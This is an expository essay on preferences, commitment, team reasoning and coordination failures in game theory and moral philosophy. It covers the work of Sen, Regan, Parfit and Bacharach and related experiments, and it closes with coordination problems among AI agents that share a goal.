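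Hausman's argument rests on the fact that economists predict what people will do from what they prefer, what they believe and what they are able to do. This works only if every other influence on choice acts through one of these three. If a promise could affect Adam's choice without affecting his preferences, an economist could know all three perfectly and still make the wrong prediction. Hausman doesn't think anyone has a complete and consistent ranking of this kind, but he considers it a useful idealisation when the alternatives are limited, as when someone is choosing between a few cars. A total ranking may also be careless or based on a whim, since "total" only means that it leaves out nothing the person finds relevant.

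Under this definition, Adam's preferences fully include his concern for Eve, whatever form it takes. The effective matrix therefore represents his preferences, while the dollar table lists only the money.

Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), objects that economists don't need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants. Guala objects instead that economists also apply the word "preference" to committees, animals and robots. He suggests treating preferences as dispositions to choose, given one's beliefs, so that an agent can have them without making judgments as a person does. Hausman accepts that his own account covers only human preferences. But Guala's version keeps the feature that matters most for games, which is that preferences reflect whatever influences the choice.

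### Sen's three assumptions

In his 1985 essay "Goals, Commitment, and Identity", Sen divided the usual assumption of self-interest into three parts. People can violate any one of them without violating the others.

*Self-centred welfare* means that how well a person's life goes depends only on their own consumption and other features of their own life, not on how anyone else is doing. Adam violates this if Eve's winnings make him happy, even if his own happiness is all he pursues.

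*Self-welfare goal* means that a person's only goal is their own welfare. Adam violates this if he wants Eve to have the money even though he will never find out whether she got it and so cannot enjoy the news.

*Self-goal choice* means that a person bases every choice entirely on pursuing their own goals, whatever those goals are. Adam would violate this only if he played Dove even though Hawk would better serve his own goals, including any goals he has for Eve.

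If Adam violates either of the first two assumptions, we can change his numbers in the effective matrix to show it. If he violates self-goal choice, the numbers stay the same, but the way he uses them to choose an action changes. When *a* is ¼, each player cares somewhat about the other, but Hawk still dominates. If both pursue their own goals, they both play Hawk, and each gets a payoff of 2.5. If both instead follow a rule that tells them to play Dove, each gets 3.75, which is a better result by their own goals.

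Peacock, in *Conclusion*, notes that Sen's descriptions of such behaviour closely resemble his earlier accounts of people acting on an "as-if" ranking. Adam and Eve might act as if *a* were 1 even though it is ¼ in their true preferences. Both benefit only if both do this. If only Eve does, she plays Dove, Adam plays Hawk, and her payoff, measured by her true preferences, falls from 2.5 to 2.

Sen thought that people get such rules from the groups they belong to. Members of a community may accept obligations to one another without asking each time how this serves their own goals, so someone can act on the goals of a family or a village instead of their own. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) credits Gary Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest, but argues that living in a society also gives people good reason to consider other people's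 goals. They can also follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals are already unselfish.

### Whose goal is it?

Many philosophers who accept that people have unselfish goals find this last step hard to believe. Sen describes an airline passenger in a window seat, enjoying the sun, whose neighbour asks him to lower the blind so he can see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and that the neighbour would be better off doing something else, but lowers the blind anyway. Sen takes this to mean that the passenger has let the neighbour pursue his goal without adopting it himself.

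Philip Pettit replies that the passenger still acted on a goal of their own. Acting intentionally involves trying to bring something about, and whatever an agent is trying to bring about is that agent's goal. The passenger's goal was to do what the neighbour asked. Pettit agrees that people change their goals out of consideration for others, but thinks it makes no sense to say they act intentionally on a goal they don't have.

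Hausman reaches a similar conclusion from his definition of preference. If the passenger's ranking includes every consideration they found relevant, it includes courtesy, so they preferred to lower the blind. In *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, a review of Hausman's book, Lehtinen (2013) argues that Hausman's real disagreement with Sen is over whether preferences are total or merely "overall". An overall preference sums up what someone likes on the whole, but it can still compete with other influences, such as duty. People can therefore knowingly choose against an overall preference, but not against a total one.

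This dispute is partly about words, since Sen and Hausman can describe the same passenger differently without disagreeing about what the passenger thought or did. But Sen's defenders believe Pettit's description leaves something out. Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that Sen's claim makes perfect sense when the goal is collective. If Adam and Eve are carrying a piano upstairs, they are trying to get it there together, and neither has a separate goal they could achieve alone. Elizabeth Anderson makes a related argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The usual analysis has each player ask only "What should I do?", but someone who identifies with a group asks "What should we do?" and then does their part.

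Adopting a goal also differs in practice from making way for it. If the passenger had adopted the goal that the neighbour play the game, we would expect them to offer a charger when the battery ran low. Someone who was only making way would do nothing. Pettit could reasonably say that this passenger had a narrower goal, namely to avoid being an obstacle. But any intentional act can be described in this way, so no behaviour could count as evidence against the claim that people always pursue their own goals. Sugden (1991) makes a similar point about the view that being rational only means making consistent choices. On that view, "rational-choice theory" is a tautology, because any theory of choice has to assume some consistent pattern.

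Sen's position has the opposite weakness. If people sometimes act against their own goals, we need evidence of those goals beyond what they do in the case at hand. Otherwise, we could explain any failed prediction by saying that the person was acting on a commitment. Sen says in *Rational Fools* that none of his criticism "stands or falls" on how we define rationality, because the main issue is whether people pursue their own interest in everything they do.

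### When every motive is already in the payoffs

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, reports that somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. The simplest explanation is that they care about the other player. In the dollar game above, we could explain why anyone played Dove by giving them an *a* greater than ½.

Binmore objects that with enough parameters, we can find a utility function to fit any behaviour, so a good fit proves little. He would take the function seriously if it also predicted what the same people did in new situations, but he knows of no case where one has. People's behaviour changes even within the same game. In public goods experiments, which are like a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, each person decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Binmore cites two independent surveys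 that both found that 90 percent of subjects end up contributing nothing when they play repeatedly against new opponents. If their early generosity came from a fixed concern for others, it should have lasted.

He thinks people start by following a habit from everyday life, where they deal with the same people repeatedly and can punish anyone who takes advantage. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a public goods game to her research assistants among the Orma, an East African people, they immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers enforce contributions to a real harambee. The Orma gave generously in Ensminger's game even though it had no punishment for holding back, and she suggests they did so because it resembled a harambee.

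Other economists, including Ernst Fehr, think the experiments reveal a substantial concern for other people. Fehr and Klaus Schmidt claim to have used results from one game to predict behaviour in others. Binmore disputes that claim, though he accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers. The two sides disagree about what belongs in the effective matrix, but both accept that it can't be worked out from the dollar amounts alone.

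Binmore also insists on separating modelling a game from analysing it. Modelling includes deciding what the players' payoffs are, and he would account for Sen's sympathy and commitment at this stage. Analysing means working out what the players will do given those payoffs. During the analysis, no one may change the payoffs or introduce a new motive.

Suppose someone follows this rule, counts everything that Adam and Eve care about, and finds that they are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both then play Dove, friendship, loyalty or commitment to a common goal can't explain it, because the payoffs already include their effects. If one of these was the reason, the payoffs were wrong and the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the payoffs were right, the players may have misunderstood the game, or it may have been part of a longer relationship that the table left out. Or they may have chosen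 in a different way, for example by *team reasoning*, in which each player works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does their part in it.

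## If two agents rank every outcome alike, will they reach the best one?

Suppose Adam and Eve have identical payoffs, counting everything they care about. Neither can gain at the other's expense, but we can prove only part of the claim that they will therefore get the outcome they both want most.

In any common-interest game with a finite number of choices, at least one combination of choices produces an outcome that everyone ranks highest. Any such combination is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can reach an outcome they prefer by switching while the others stay put.

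Several players switching together couldn't do better either. And the proof doesn't need fully identical preferences, only agreement about which outcome is best.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by abandoning Dove. Players with identical preferences have no such incentive to abandon the best outcome. But the proof doesn't show whether they will reach it, because a game can have more than one equilibrium.

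### Hi-Lo

In the game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without communicating:

| | Eve chooses High | Eve chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Adam chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing High is an equilibrium, as the proof requires, but so is both choosing Low, because a player who switched to High alone would reduce both players' payoffs from 1 to 0.

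There is also an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. If Eve chooses High with probability *p*, Adam can expect 2*p* from High and 1 − *p* from Low. These are equal when *p* is ⅓, so if each player chooses High a third of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They both choose High one time in nine, both choose Low four times in nine, and make different choices four times in nine. The average payoff is 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 4/9, or ⅔, which is less than the 1 they would each get by settling on Low. This equilibrium is fragile, since Adam should always choose High if he thinks the probability that Eve will do so is even slightly above ⅓.

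Gold and Sugden (2007) report in *Theories of Team Agency* that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in Hi-Lo experiments, even when the choices have neutral labels. But it is hard to explain why High is the rational choice. Standard game theory assumes that each player maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs, that each knows the other does this, and so on. So Adam should choose High if he expects Eve to choose High, and Low if he expects her to choose Low. But her choice depends in the same way on what she expects him to do. They both prefer the High equilibrium, but neither can infer from this alone what the other will choose.

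A single person making both choices would pick High twice, but two players with the same preferences might not. Luce and Raiffa missed this difference when they treated such players as one individual.

### Whiff and Poof

The philosopher Donald Regan used a game with the same structure to criticise a moral theory. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines a moral universe containing only two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers show how good the world will be overall:

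| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

According to *act-utilitarianism*, an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent in the circumstances, which include what other people do. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the world is worth 6. It would have been worth 0 if only Whiff had pushed, so Whiff acted rightly, and so did Poof for the same reason. Both did everything the theory requires, but the world is 4 units worse than they could have made it together. They share an agent-neutral goal, so selfishness isn't the cause, and the problem would remain even if both knew the whole table.

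Regan thought that critics and defenders of act-utilitarianism had both confused two questions. The first is whether the best result is guaranteed if everyone satisfies the theory, and the example of Whiff and Poof shows that it isn't. The second is whether everyone can satisfy the theory and still produce the best result, and they always can. The argument is the equilibrium proof in moral terms. Suppose a group produces the best result possible, but one member, Smith, acts wrongly by act-utilitarian standards. Then Smith could have improved the result by acting differently, so it wasn't the best possible.

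The distinction matters for a common objection to act-utilitarianism. Suppose that no single walk across a lawn does noticeable damage, and that each one saves somebody time. According to the objection, act-utilitarians must all walk across and ruin the lawn. Regan replies that if the damage from everyone's crossing outweighs all the time saved, at least one crossing must do more harm than good, and whoever makes it acts wrongly. But once the grass is dead, another crossing does no harm, so everyone may be acting rightly when everyone crosses. Act-utilitarianism therefore allows the lawn to be ruined but doesn't require it.

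### Isn't it obvious that both should push?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational, well-meaning agents who understood such a situation, and knew this about each other, would act as if they had agreed on a plan. Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. But he says act-utilitarianism can't explain why this is obvious, because they satisfy it equally well when neither pushes.

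Whiff might instead reason that, knowing nothing about Poof, he should treat Poof as equally likely to push or not. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. If Poof reasons in the same way, both push. But this result depends on the numbers. Regan changes one of them, so that the world is worth 5 rather than 0 if only Whiff pushes. With equal odds, Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, while Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing. So Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't, which leaves them with 5, less than they would get if both pushed or if neither did.

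An appeal to symmetry has a similar weakness. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so perhaps they should do the same thing, and the best thing for both to do is push. Regan answers with a game worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, so the best result requires them to act differently. J. J. C. Smart, a leading defender of act-utilitarianism, suggested that in such cases each agent should randomise, using the probabilities that would be best for everyone to adopt. Here, each should push with a probability of 80%, which gives an average of 3.2, more than if both push but less than the possible 4.

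In a more ingenious argument, Whiff reasons, "Poof always does the right thing. If I push, the right thing for him is to push, so he will. If I don't, he won't. I am therefore choosing between 10 and 6." Regan objects that Whiff has assumed too much. Even if Poof in fact acts rightly, it doesn't follow that he would act rightly whatever Whiff did. Poof may leave his button alone for reasons of his own, and be right to do so only because Whiff happens to leave his alone too. If both could reason in Whiff's way, each one's choice would have to determine the other's, but in the example neither can influence the other.

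Letting Whiff and Poof talk freely beforehand doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best outcome. Suppose they agree to push. Regan points out that Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it. The same is true for Poof, so they satisfy act-utilitarianism if they both keep the agreement or both break it. The agreement helps only if it changes what they expect of each other, and Regan finds nothing in act-utilitarianism that ensures it will.

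Regan understates how useful talk is, though he may be right about the logic. When preferences are identical, a listener has no reason to suspect a trick. If Whiff says he will push and Poof believes him, Whiff wants to push. If Whiff were planning not to push, he would want Poof to know that too. The agreement could still fail if each treated the other's words as meaningless, but people who share a language rarely do this when they want the same outcome.

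### Co-operating with whoever else is co-operating

Regan concludes that the problem comes from judging agents only by their acts. He calls a moral theory *adaptable* if the people who satisfy it, however many, are certain to produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory of the form "do the act which…" is adaptable.

The two-button example shows why. If Poof doesn't push, an adaptable theory must require Whiff not to push either, because pushing would give 0 and not pushing would give 6. For the same reason, it must require Poof not to push if Whiff doesn't. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, but they get 6 when together they could have had 10, which means the theory isn't adaptable after all.

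Regan's alternative, *co-operative utilitarianism*, requires each agent to follow a decision procedure. The agent should be willing to help produce the best result, and should find out who else is willing and able to help and what the rest will do. The agent should then work out the best plan for the willing group, given how the rest will behave, and carry out their own part of it.

If Whiff and Poof are both willing and recognise this about each other, they both push. If Poof is selfish or confused and won't push, Whiff should leave his button alone and get the 6. Someone who followed the simpler rule of always doing their part in the best plan for everyone would push anyway and get 0. If neither pushes, Whiff and Poof can't both have satisfied co-operative utilitarianism, because at least one was unwilling, failed to recognise a willing partner, or didn't carry out the plan.

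The drawback is that whether Poof is available to co-operate depends partly on whether he can tell that Whiff is available, which depends on whether Whiff can tell that Poof is. Derek Parfit, who had read Regan's manuscript for the publisher, thought the theory extremely complicated and, as Regan himself admitted, a partial failure. It could not fully explain how the agents manage to co-operate.

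### Each acts rightly, but we act wrongly

In *What We Together Do*, a draft he described as very rough, Parfit (1988) proposed replacing the second half of Regan's book with a single sentence. Act-utilitarians usually judge one act at a time, but they could also judge sets of acts. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each has acted rightly, but together they have acted wrongly, because together they had an alternative that neither had alone. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, just as there is none in saying that several people are each weak but strong together.

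He compared the agents to people on a map where higher ground represents better outcomes. When neither pushes, they are on the lower of two peaks. Either would go downhill by moving alone, but they could reach the higher peak by moving together.

Judging sets of acts shows that Whiff and Poof have failed, but it doesn't help them succeed. Parfit didn't think it needed to, because he distinguished what would be right given all the facts from what is right given the evidence. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. Closing one floodgate would save all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another would do the reverse. Closing a third would save nine in either case. We should close the third, even though we know that one of the other two would save all ten. In the same way, Whiff has to act on his best prediction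 of what Poof will do.

Parfit thought this prediction was easy because of what Schelling called *salience*. People can coordinate on an option that stands out if each expects it to stand out to the other. If two people have to call the same side of a coin without conferring, most will call heads. In Whiff and Poof's case, the best outcome stands out because no other outcome is as good. Parfit added that egoists whose interests coincided could solve the problem in the same way, so no special moral theory is needed. He admitted that salience can fail, for example if a convincing joker tells each agent that the other won't push.

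Salience can also lead people away from the best outcome. Parfit imagines two rescuers who can't communicate and who save lives only if they choose the same option:

| | You do A | You do B | You do C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I do A** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **I do B** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **I do C** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Nothing distinguishes B from C, so if both rescuers try to save ten people, they have an even chance of choosing differently and saving no one. On average, they save five. Because A is unique, they can expect to meet there and save nine. Here, two agents who rank every outcome alike and reason well should aim for an outcome that neither ranks first.

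The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a related idea into their general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988. Their principle of *payoff dominance* selects an equilibrium that is better for every player than any other, so it picks High in Hi-Lo. According to Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Harsanyi and Selten made an exception for options that players can't tell apart. Players should first allow for the risk of choosing different ones. This would rule out B and C in the rescue.

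But neither salience nor payoff dominance shows that High follows from the assumption that each player maximises their own expected payoff. Salience depends on what people notice and expect others to notice. Payoff dominance is an extra principle, and Adam can safely follow it only if he expects Eve to follow it too.

### How caring for each other can create the problem

In Adam and Eve's dollar game from the previous section, caring only about the total made Dove the better choice whatever the other player did. That was due to the particular numbers. Gold and Sugden give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Selfish players both defect, whatever they expect the other to do, and get 6 each.

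Now suppose both players care only about their average payoff, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they choose differently. This changes the dilemma into a version of Hi-Lo, but both defecting is still an equilibrium. If the players guess wrong about each other, they average 5, which is less than the 6 the selfish players averaged by both defecting.

Caring about the total can even put a good result at risk when selfish people would have been certain to get it. Suppose two households share an old generator, and each can leave and buy solar panels. The panels are worth 4 to any household that buys them. The generator is worth 3 to each household if both keep it, but only 1 to a household that has to pay for its upkeep alone:

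| | Second household buys panels | Second household keeps generator |
|---|---|---|
| **First household buys panels** | 4, 4 | 4, 1 |
| **First household keeps generator** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A selfish household buys panels whatever its neighbour does, so both buy them and reach the best possible total, 8. A household that cares about the total should also buy panels if it expects its neighbour to do so. But if it expects its neighbour to keep the generator, buying panels would give a total of 5, and keeping the generator would give 6. Both households may therefore keep the generator for each other's sake, which lowers the total from 8 to 6. This outcome is an equilibrium even without complete altruism, as long as each household values a unit for its neighbour at more than half a unit for itself.

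Both households know they would be better off if they both bought panels. Selfishness would have led each to buy them without having to predict what the other would do, but their concern for each other has removed that motive.

### The Altruist's Dilemma

Hayward's *Doing Our "Best"?* describes a larger version of this problem. Henry leaves university wanting to do as much good as he can, and consults an organisation called Doing the Best We Can. It agrees that certain political reforms would do a great deal of good, but reform needs many campaigners and too few are likely to come forward. So it advises him to find a well-paid job and give money to effective charities. Henry then realises that many of his talented peers are getting the same advice, which is one reason there are too few campaigners. Each of them does the most good they can, given what the others are doing, but together they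 could have done more.

In Hayward's two-player Hi-Lo game, the players get 20 if both choose the better option, 10 if both choose the worse one, and nothing if their choices differ. If each player assumes the other is equally likely to choose either option, the better one is worth 10 on average and the worse one 5, so both choose the better one. With more people, the same assumption can lead everyone to choose badly. Suppose ten graduates can each campaign or donate. A donor does 1 unit of good, while reform does 100 but requires all ten to campaign. Under the same assumption, each graduate puts the chance that the other nine all campaign at 1 in 512. Campaigning is then worth about 0.2 units on average and donating is worth 1, so all ten donate and do 10 units of good instead of 100.

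Hayward concludes that morality gives each of us two kinds of reasons. One kind favours doing whatever will have the best results, given what others can be expected to do. The other, which Hayward calls team reasons, favours playing one's part in the best thing the group can do together. But Henry does more good by following team reasons only if enough of his peers follow them too, so he faces the coordination problem again when he decides which kind to follow. Hayward proposes a political and social solution, in which norms and institutions lead people to cooperate by default. Henry can then predict that his peers will campaign, and both kinds of reasons will favour campaigning.

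Hayward argues that the organisation could not have solved the problem by advising everyone to campaign, because the graduates follow advice only if they can see that it is already rational. This seems to overlook that public advice can change what each graduate expects the others to do. If Henry believes that enough of his peers will follow the advice, he has a good reason to follow it himself. Optimism from the organisation could therefore have been self-fulfilling, as its pessimism was.

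### "What should we do?"

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold, among others, think that team reasoning solves Hi-Lo. Adam's best choice as an individual depends on what Eve chooses. As a team reasoner, he asks what the two of them should do. They should clearly both choose High, so he chooses High.

Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument with explicit premises. Suppose each member of a group identifies with it, meaning that they think of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. Each member wants to maximise the same measure of the group's success, and one combination of actions does this better than any other. Suppose also that everyone knows all of this, knows that the others know it, and so on. Each member should then choose their own part of that combination. When the group has only one member, this is ordinary individual reasoning.

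The argument works in Hi-Lo without Adam having to predict Eve's choice from her private calculations. It does not determine a choice in Parfit's rescue, where two combinations tie for best. It also assumes that Adam knows Eve identifies with the pair, and theorists disagree about where this identification comes from. Regan thought morality required people to co-operate with anyone else who was willing. Bacharach thought identification depended on how people see the situation, and that Hi-Lo usually makes them think in terms of "we". Others trace it to a public promise or commitment.

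Bacharach's theory lets people allow for uncertainty about who is on the team. In Gold and Sugden's Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff is 8 if both players cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. Suppose each player has a probability *w* of thinking as a team member, and anyone who doesn't think this way defects. If team members cooperate, the expected average payoff is 6 − 2*w* + 4*w*². If they defect, it is 6. Cooperating is better only if *w* is more than ½. It yields 6.24 when *w* is 60%, and 5.84 when *w* is 40%. This partly answers Hayward's worry, because team members need not cooperate blindly, but they do need some idea of how likely others are to think as they do.

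In the Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoning changes both the players' goal and their method of pursuing it, since players who had been pursuing their own payoffs start pursuing the group's. In Hi-Lo, the group's payoff is the same as each player's, so only the method changes. Gold and Sugden argue that familiar changes of motive can't explain why people choose High. Disliking inequality gives players no reason to choose High, because their payoffs are equal in every cell. Players who like to return kindness can still both choose Low, because when one player chooses Low, the other can give them the most by choosing Low too.

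In *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, Duijf (2021) disagrees with the consensus that no credible change in payoffs could produce the same choices as team reasoning. If people care about which group actions they take part in, and not only about outcomes, individual payoffs can lead to those choices. Duijf concedes that these payoffs are unorthodox, and shows that a large class of more familiar ones lead to actions that team reasoning rules out.

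A crude example of such a change is to give each Hi-Lo player a bonus of 2 for choosing High, their part in the best combination. High is now worth 4 to Adam if Eve chooses High and 2 if she chooses Low, while Low is worth 0 if she chooses High and 1 if she chooses Low. High is better for him whatever she does, so the puzzle disappears. But Adam and Eve no longer have identical preferences, because if they choose differently, the one who chose High gets 2 and the other gets nothing. The bonus also changes what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had already chosen Low. He would still choose High, but if he were using team reasoning to pursue his original goal, he would choose Low, because that would be the best they could still do.

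If the original payoffs were already complete, we cannot add the bonus, so we have to explain the choice of High by how the players reason or what they expect of each other.

### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known experimental evidence that people can agree on the best outcome and still miss it comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford describes the design and results in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without communicating. In every round, each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own effort. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort. These are some of the possible earnings:

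| Own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | Impossible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | Impossible | Impossible | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone. There are therefore seven equilibria of this kind, and the payoff-dominant one, where all the students earn most, is the one where everyone chooses 7. But the students' first choices varied widely, and their efforts then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% were choosing the lowest effort.

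Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, effort collapsed again, and 84% reached the lowest level within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, since they behaved very differently when the cost changed.

Only the version without a cost is a common-interest game in the strict sense. Everyone earns the same amount, from 80 cents if the lowest effort is 1 to $2 if it is 7. In the version with a cost, the students agree about which outcome is best, but their preferences aren't identical. If one student chooses 7 and another chooses 1, the first earns 10 cents and the second earns 70, so each would rather be the one who made less effort. The famous collapse is therefore evidence about people who agree on the best outcome, which is enough to make it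 an equilibrium, but who individually earn less when others don't match their effort.

Removing the cost of effort made the students' payoffs identical, but it also removed the risk, so the result doesn't show that identical payoffs solve the problem. When effort is free, choosing 7 can never leave a student worse off than choosing a lower number. In Hi-Lo, the payoffs are also identical, but choosing High is worse than choosing Low if the other player chooses Low.

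Group size made a large difference when effort was costly. When van Huyck and colleagues put students in fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. Crawford attributes the collapse in large groups to the students' uncertainty about one another, because a single low choice wastes everyone else's effort. Suppose a student in a group of 15 is choosing between 1 and 7 and expects each of the others to choose one of those two numbers. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is more than half. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to choose 7, each of the 14 must be at least 95% likely to do so. In a pair, the other student only has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7.

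If the 15 students pool their earnings and share them equally, their payoffs become identical but the risk remains. Going from 1 to 7 still costs the pool 60 cents, but it adds $18 if everyone else has chosen 7. A student who wants the pool to be as large as possible should now choose 7 if there is more than a 1 in 30 chance that all the others will. That requires each of the others to be about 78% likely to choose 7, down from 95% without pooling. Pooling makes the best outcome much easier to reach, but everyone choosing 1 is still an equilibrium. A student who expects even one of the others to choose 1 should also choose 1 to keep the pool as large as possible.

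## Why do AI agents given one goal still fail to coordinate?

The students in the minimum-effort experiments had to guess one another's choices, but they all knew the rules and the possible payoffs. Agents working on a real task usually know less. One may have read only the error log, and another only the customer's complaint. Even if they rank every outcome the same way, they can disagree about which action will lead to the one they want.

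### Teams with different information

In 1955 the economist Jacob Marschak began to work out a theory of teams, which he and Roy Radner developed in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They used *team* to mean a group whose members have identical preferences but different information. Members of such a team don't need bribes or threats to do their part, but the team still has to decide what each member should find out, whom they should tell, and how they should act on what they know.

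Suppose Adam and Eve sell time on their firm's only machine. Each morning, both receive an offer, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to the firm. If both accept, the firm must cancel both jobs and earns nothing. If they can't talk, their best rule is for Adam to accept every offer and Eve to refuse every offer, which earns 6 on average. If each instead accepts only offers worth 10, the firm earns 5 on average, because on half of all mornings they both accept or both refuse.

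Now suppose Adam tells Eve whether his offer is worth 10. If it is, he accepts it; otherwise, Eve accepts hers. They earn 8 on average, as much as one person who could see both offers, and Eve doesn't need to tell Adam anything. Adam's message is worth 2, so he shouldn't send it if it costs more than that.

Adam and Eve would both vote for this rule. But the theory assumes that someone can choose a rule for the whole team, so it doesn't explain how separate players select the same equilibrium.

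Bengt Holmström, another economist, used "team" differently in 1982. His team members produce something jointly, but each bears the burden of their own effort. Suppose two partners split their firm's income equally, and an extra hour of work brings in 30 but takes effort that whoever does it values at 20. The partner who does the work receives only 15 and ends up worse off, so each would rather leave it to the other. Their preferences aren't identical, and telling them more about what needs doing won't make either of them want to do it.

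### Planning with a single reward

Computer scientists model multi-step team problems as *decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes*, or Dec-POMDPs. At each step, every agent receives an observation that the others may not see and then chooses an action. Together, the actions change the state of the world and produce one reward that all the agents share. A solution gives each agent a plan for what to do after every sequence of observations it might receive.

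Even a short task allows a great many plans. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and receive one of two possible observations between steps. In a task with five steps, each agent's plan must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. Each agent therefore has 2³¹ (about two billion) possible plans, which makes more than four quintillion pairs of plans. With ten steps, each plan must cover 1,023 situations.

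A single agent can avoid checking every plan by starting at the last step and working backwards, choosing the best action in each situation separately. This doesn't work for two agents, Adam and Eve, who see different things. Adam's best action depends on what Eve will do, and he has to allow for every situation she might be in, given what he has seen.

In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint plan for a Dec-POMDP over a limited number of steps is *NEXP-complete*, even with two agents. This puts it among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. No algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, the problem would reduce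 to a single-agent one, which most specialists believe is easier.

The proof concerns finding the best possible plan in the hardest cases, so agents may still find good plans for ordinary tasks. But it shows that sharing one reward doesn't make planning easy.

### Learning separately

Agents can also learn by trial and error. In 1998 Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier used the *climbing game* to show how this can go wrong. Both players receive the payoff in the cell they reach:

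| | Eve chooses Left | Eve chooses Centre | Eve chooses Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam chooses Top** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Adam chooses Middle** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Adam chooses Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose Adam and Eve don't know the table. They start by choosing at random, and each tracks the payoffs from their own actions. Adam averages −6.3 from Top, −5.7 from Middle and 1.7 from Bottom, so he comes to prefer Bottom. Eve averages −6.3 from Left, −7.7 from Centre and 3.7 from Right, so she comes to prefer Right. They then choose Bottom and Right, and get 5 each time.

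While Eve is choosing Right, Adam discovers that Middle earns 6. Once he settles on Middle, Eve discovers that Centre earns 7. They stay with Middle and Centre because either of them would do worse by changing alone. They could still earn 11 by choosing Top and Left, but if one of them switches first, they both lose 30. If Eve thinks Adam will choose either Top or Middle, she should choose Left only if she is at least 77% sure he will choose Top.

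Players who know the payoff table can at least see which outcome is best. Here, the players have to learn from experience, and each one's early mistakes teach the other to avoid its own half of the best combination. More generally, when several agents are learning at once, it can be hard to tell whose action caused a good or bad result, a problem Hammond and colleagues discuss as *credit assignment*.

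Agents that choose their own goals during training may coordinate less well when they are later given the same one. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) put two simulated agents in a room with six landmarks. Some goals required an agent to reach one landmark, and others required the pair to reach two different ones. With 21 goals to choose from, agents that picked at random would rarely pick the same one. Agents trained this way earned an average reward of 0.83 when tested on a shared goal, compared with 0.92 for agents that had always trained with the same goal as their partner.

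Even when both agents were pursuing the same pair of landmarks, they had to settle which agent would go to which landmark. Neither could see which way the other was heading, so they mostly solved this by forming habits. Agents that had always trained on matching goals went to their own preferred landmark 92% of the time, compared with 72% for agents that had picked goals independently.

The researchers also let one agent send the other a signal before each attempt. The signals had no meaning at first, but the agents learned to use them and did almost as well as pairs that always received matching goals. Sometimes they coordinated without matching their goals. If the first agent signalled that it was going to one landmark, the second might choose a goal that paired that landmark with another, and go to the other one. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to hearing that your housemate is buying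 pasta and deciding to buy the sauce.

### Conventions that don't match

Agents that share a goal can fail because they have learned different ways to coordinate, even if each way would work when everyone used it. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. A separate model described the traffic scenes to both. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, usually by not clearing a path. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

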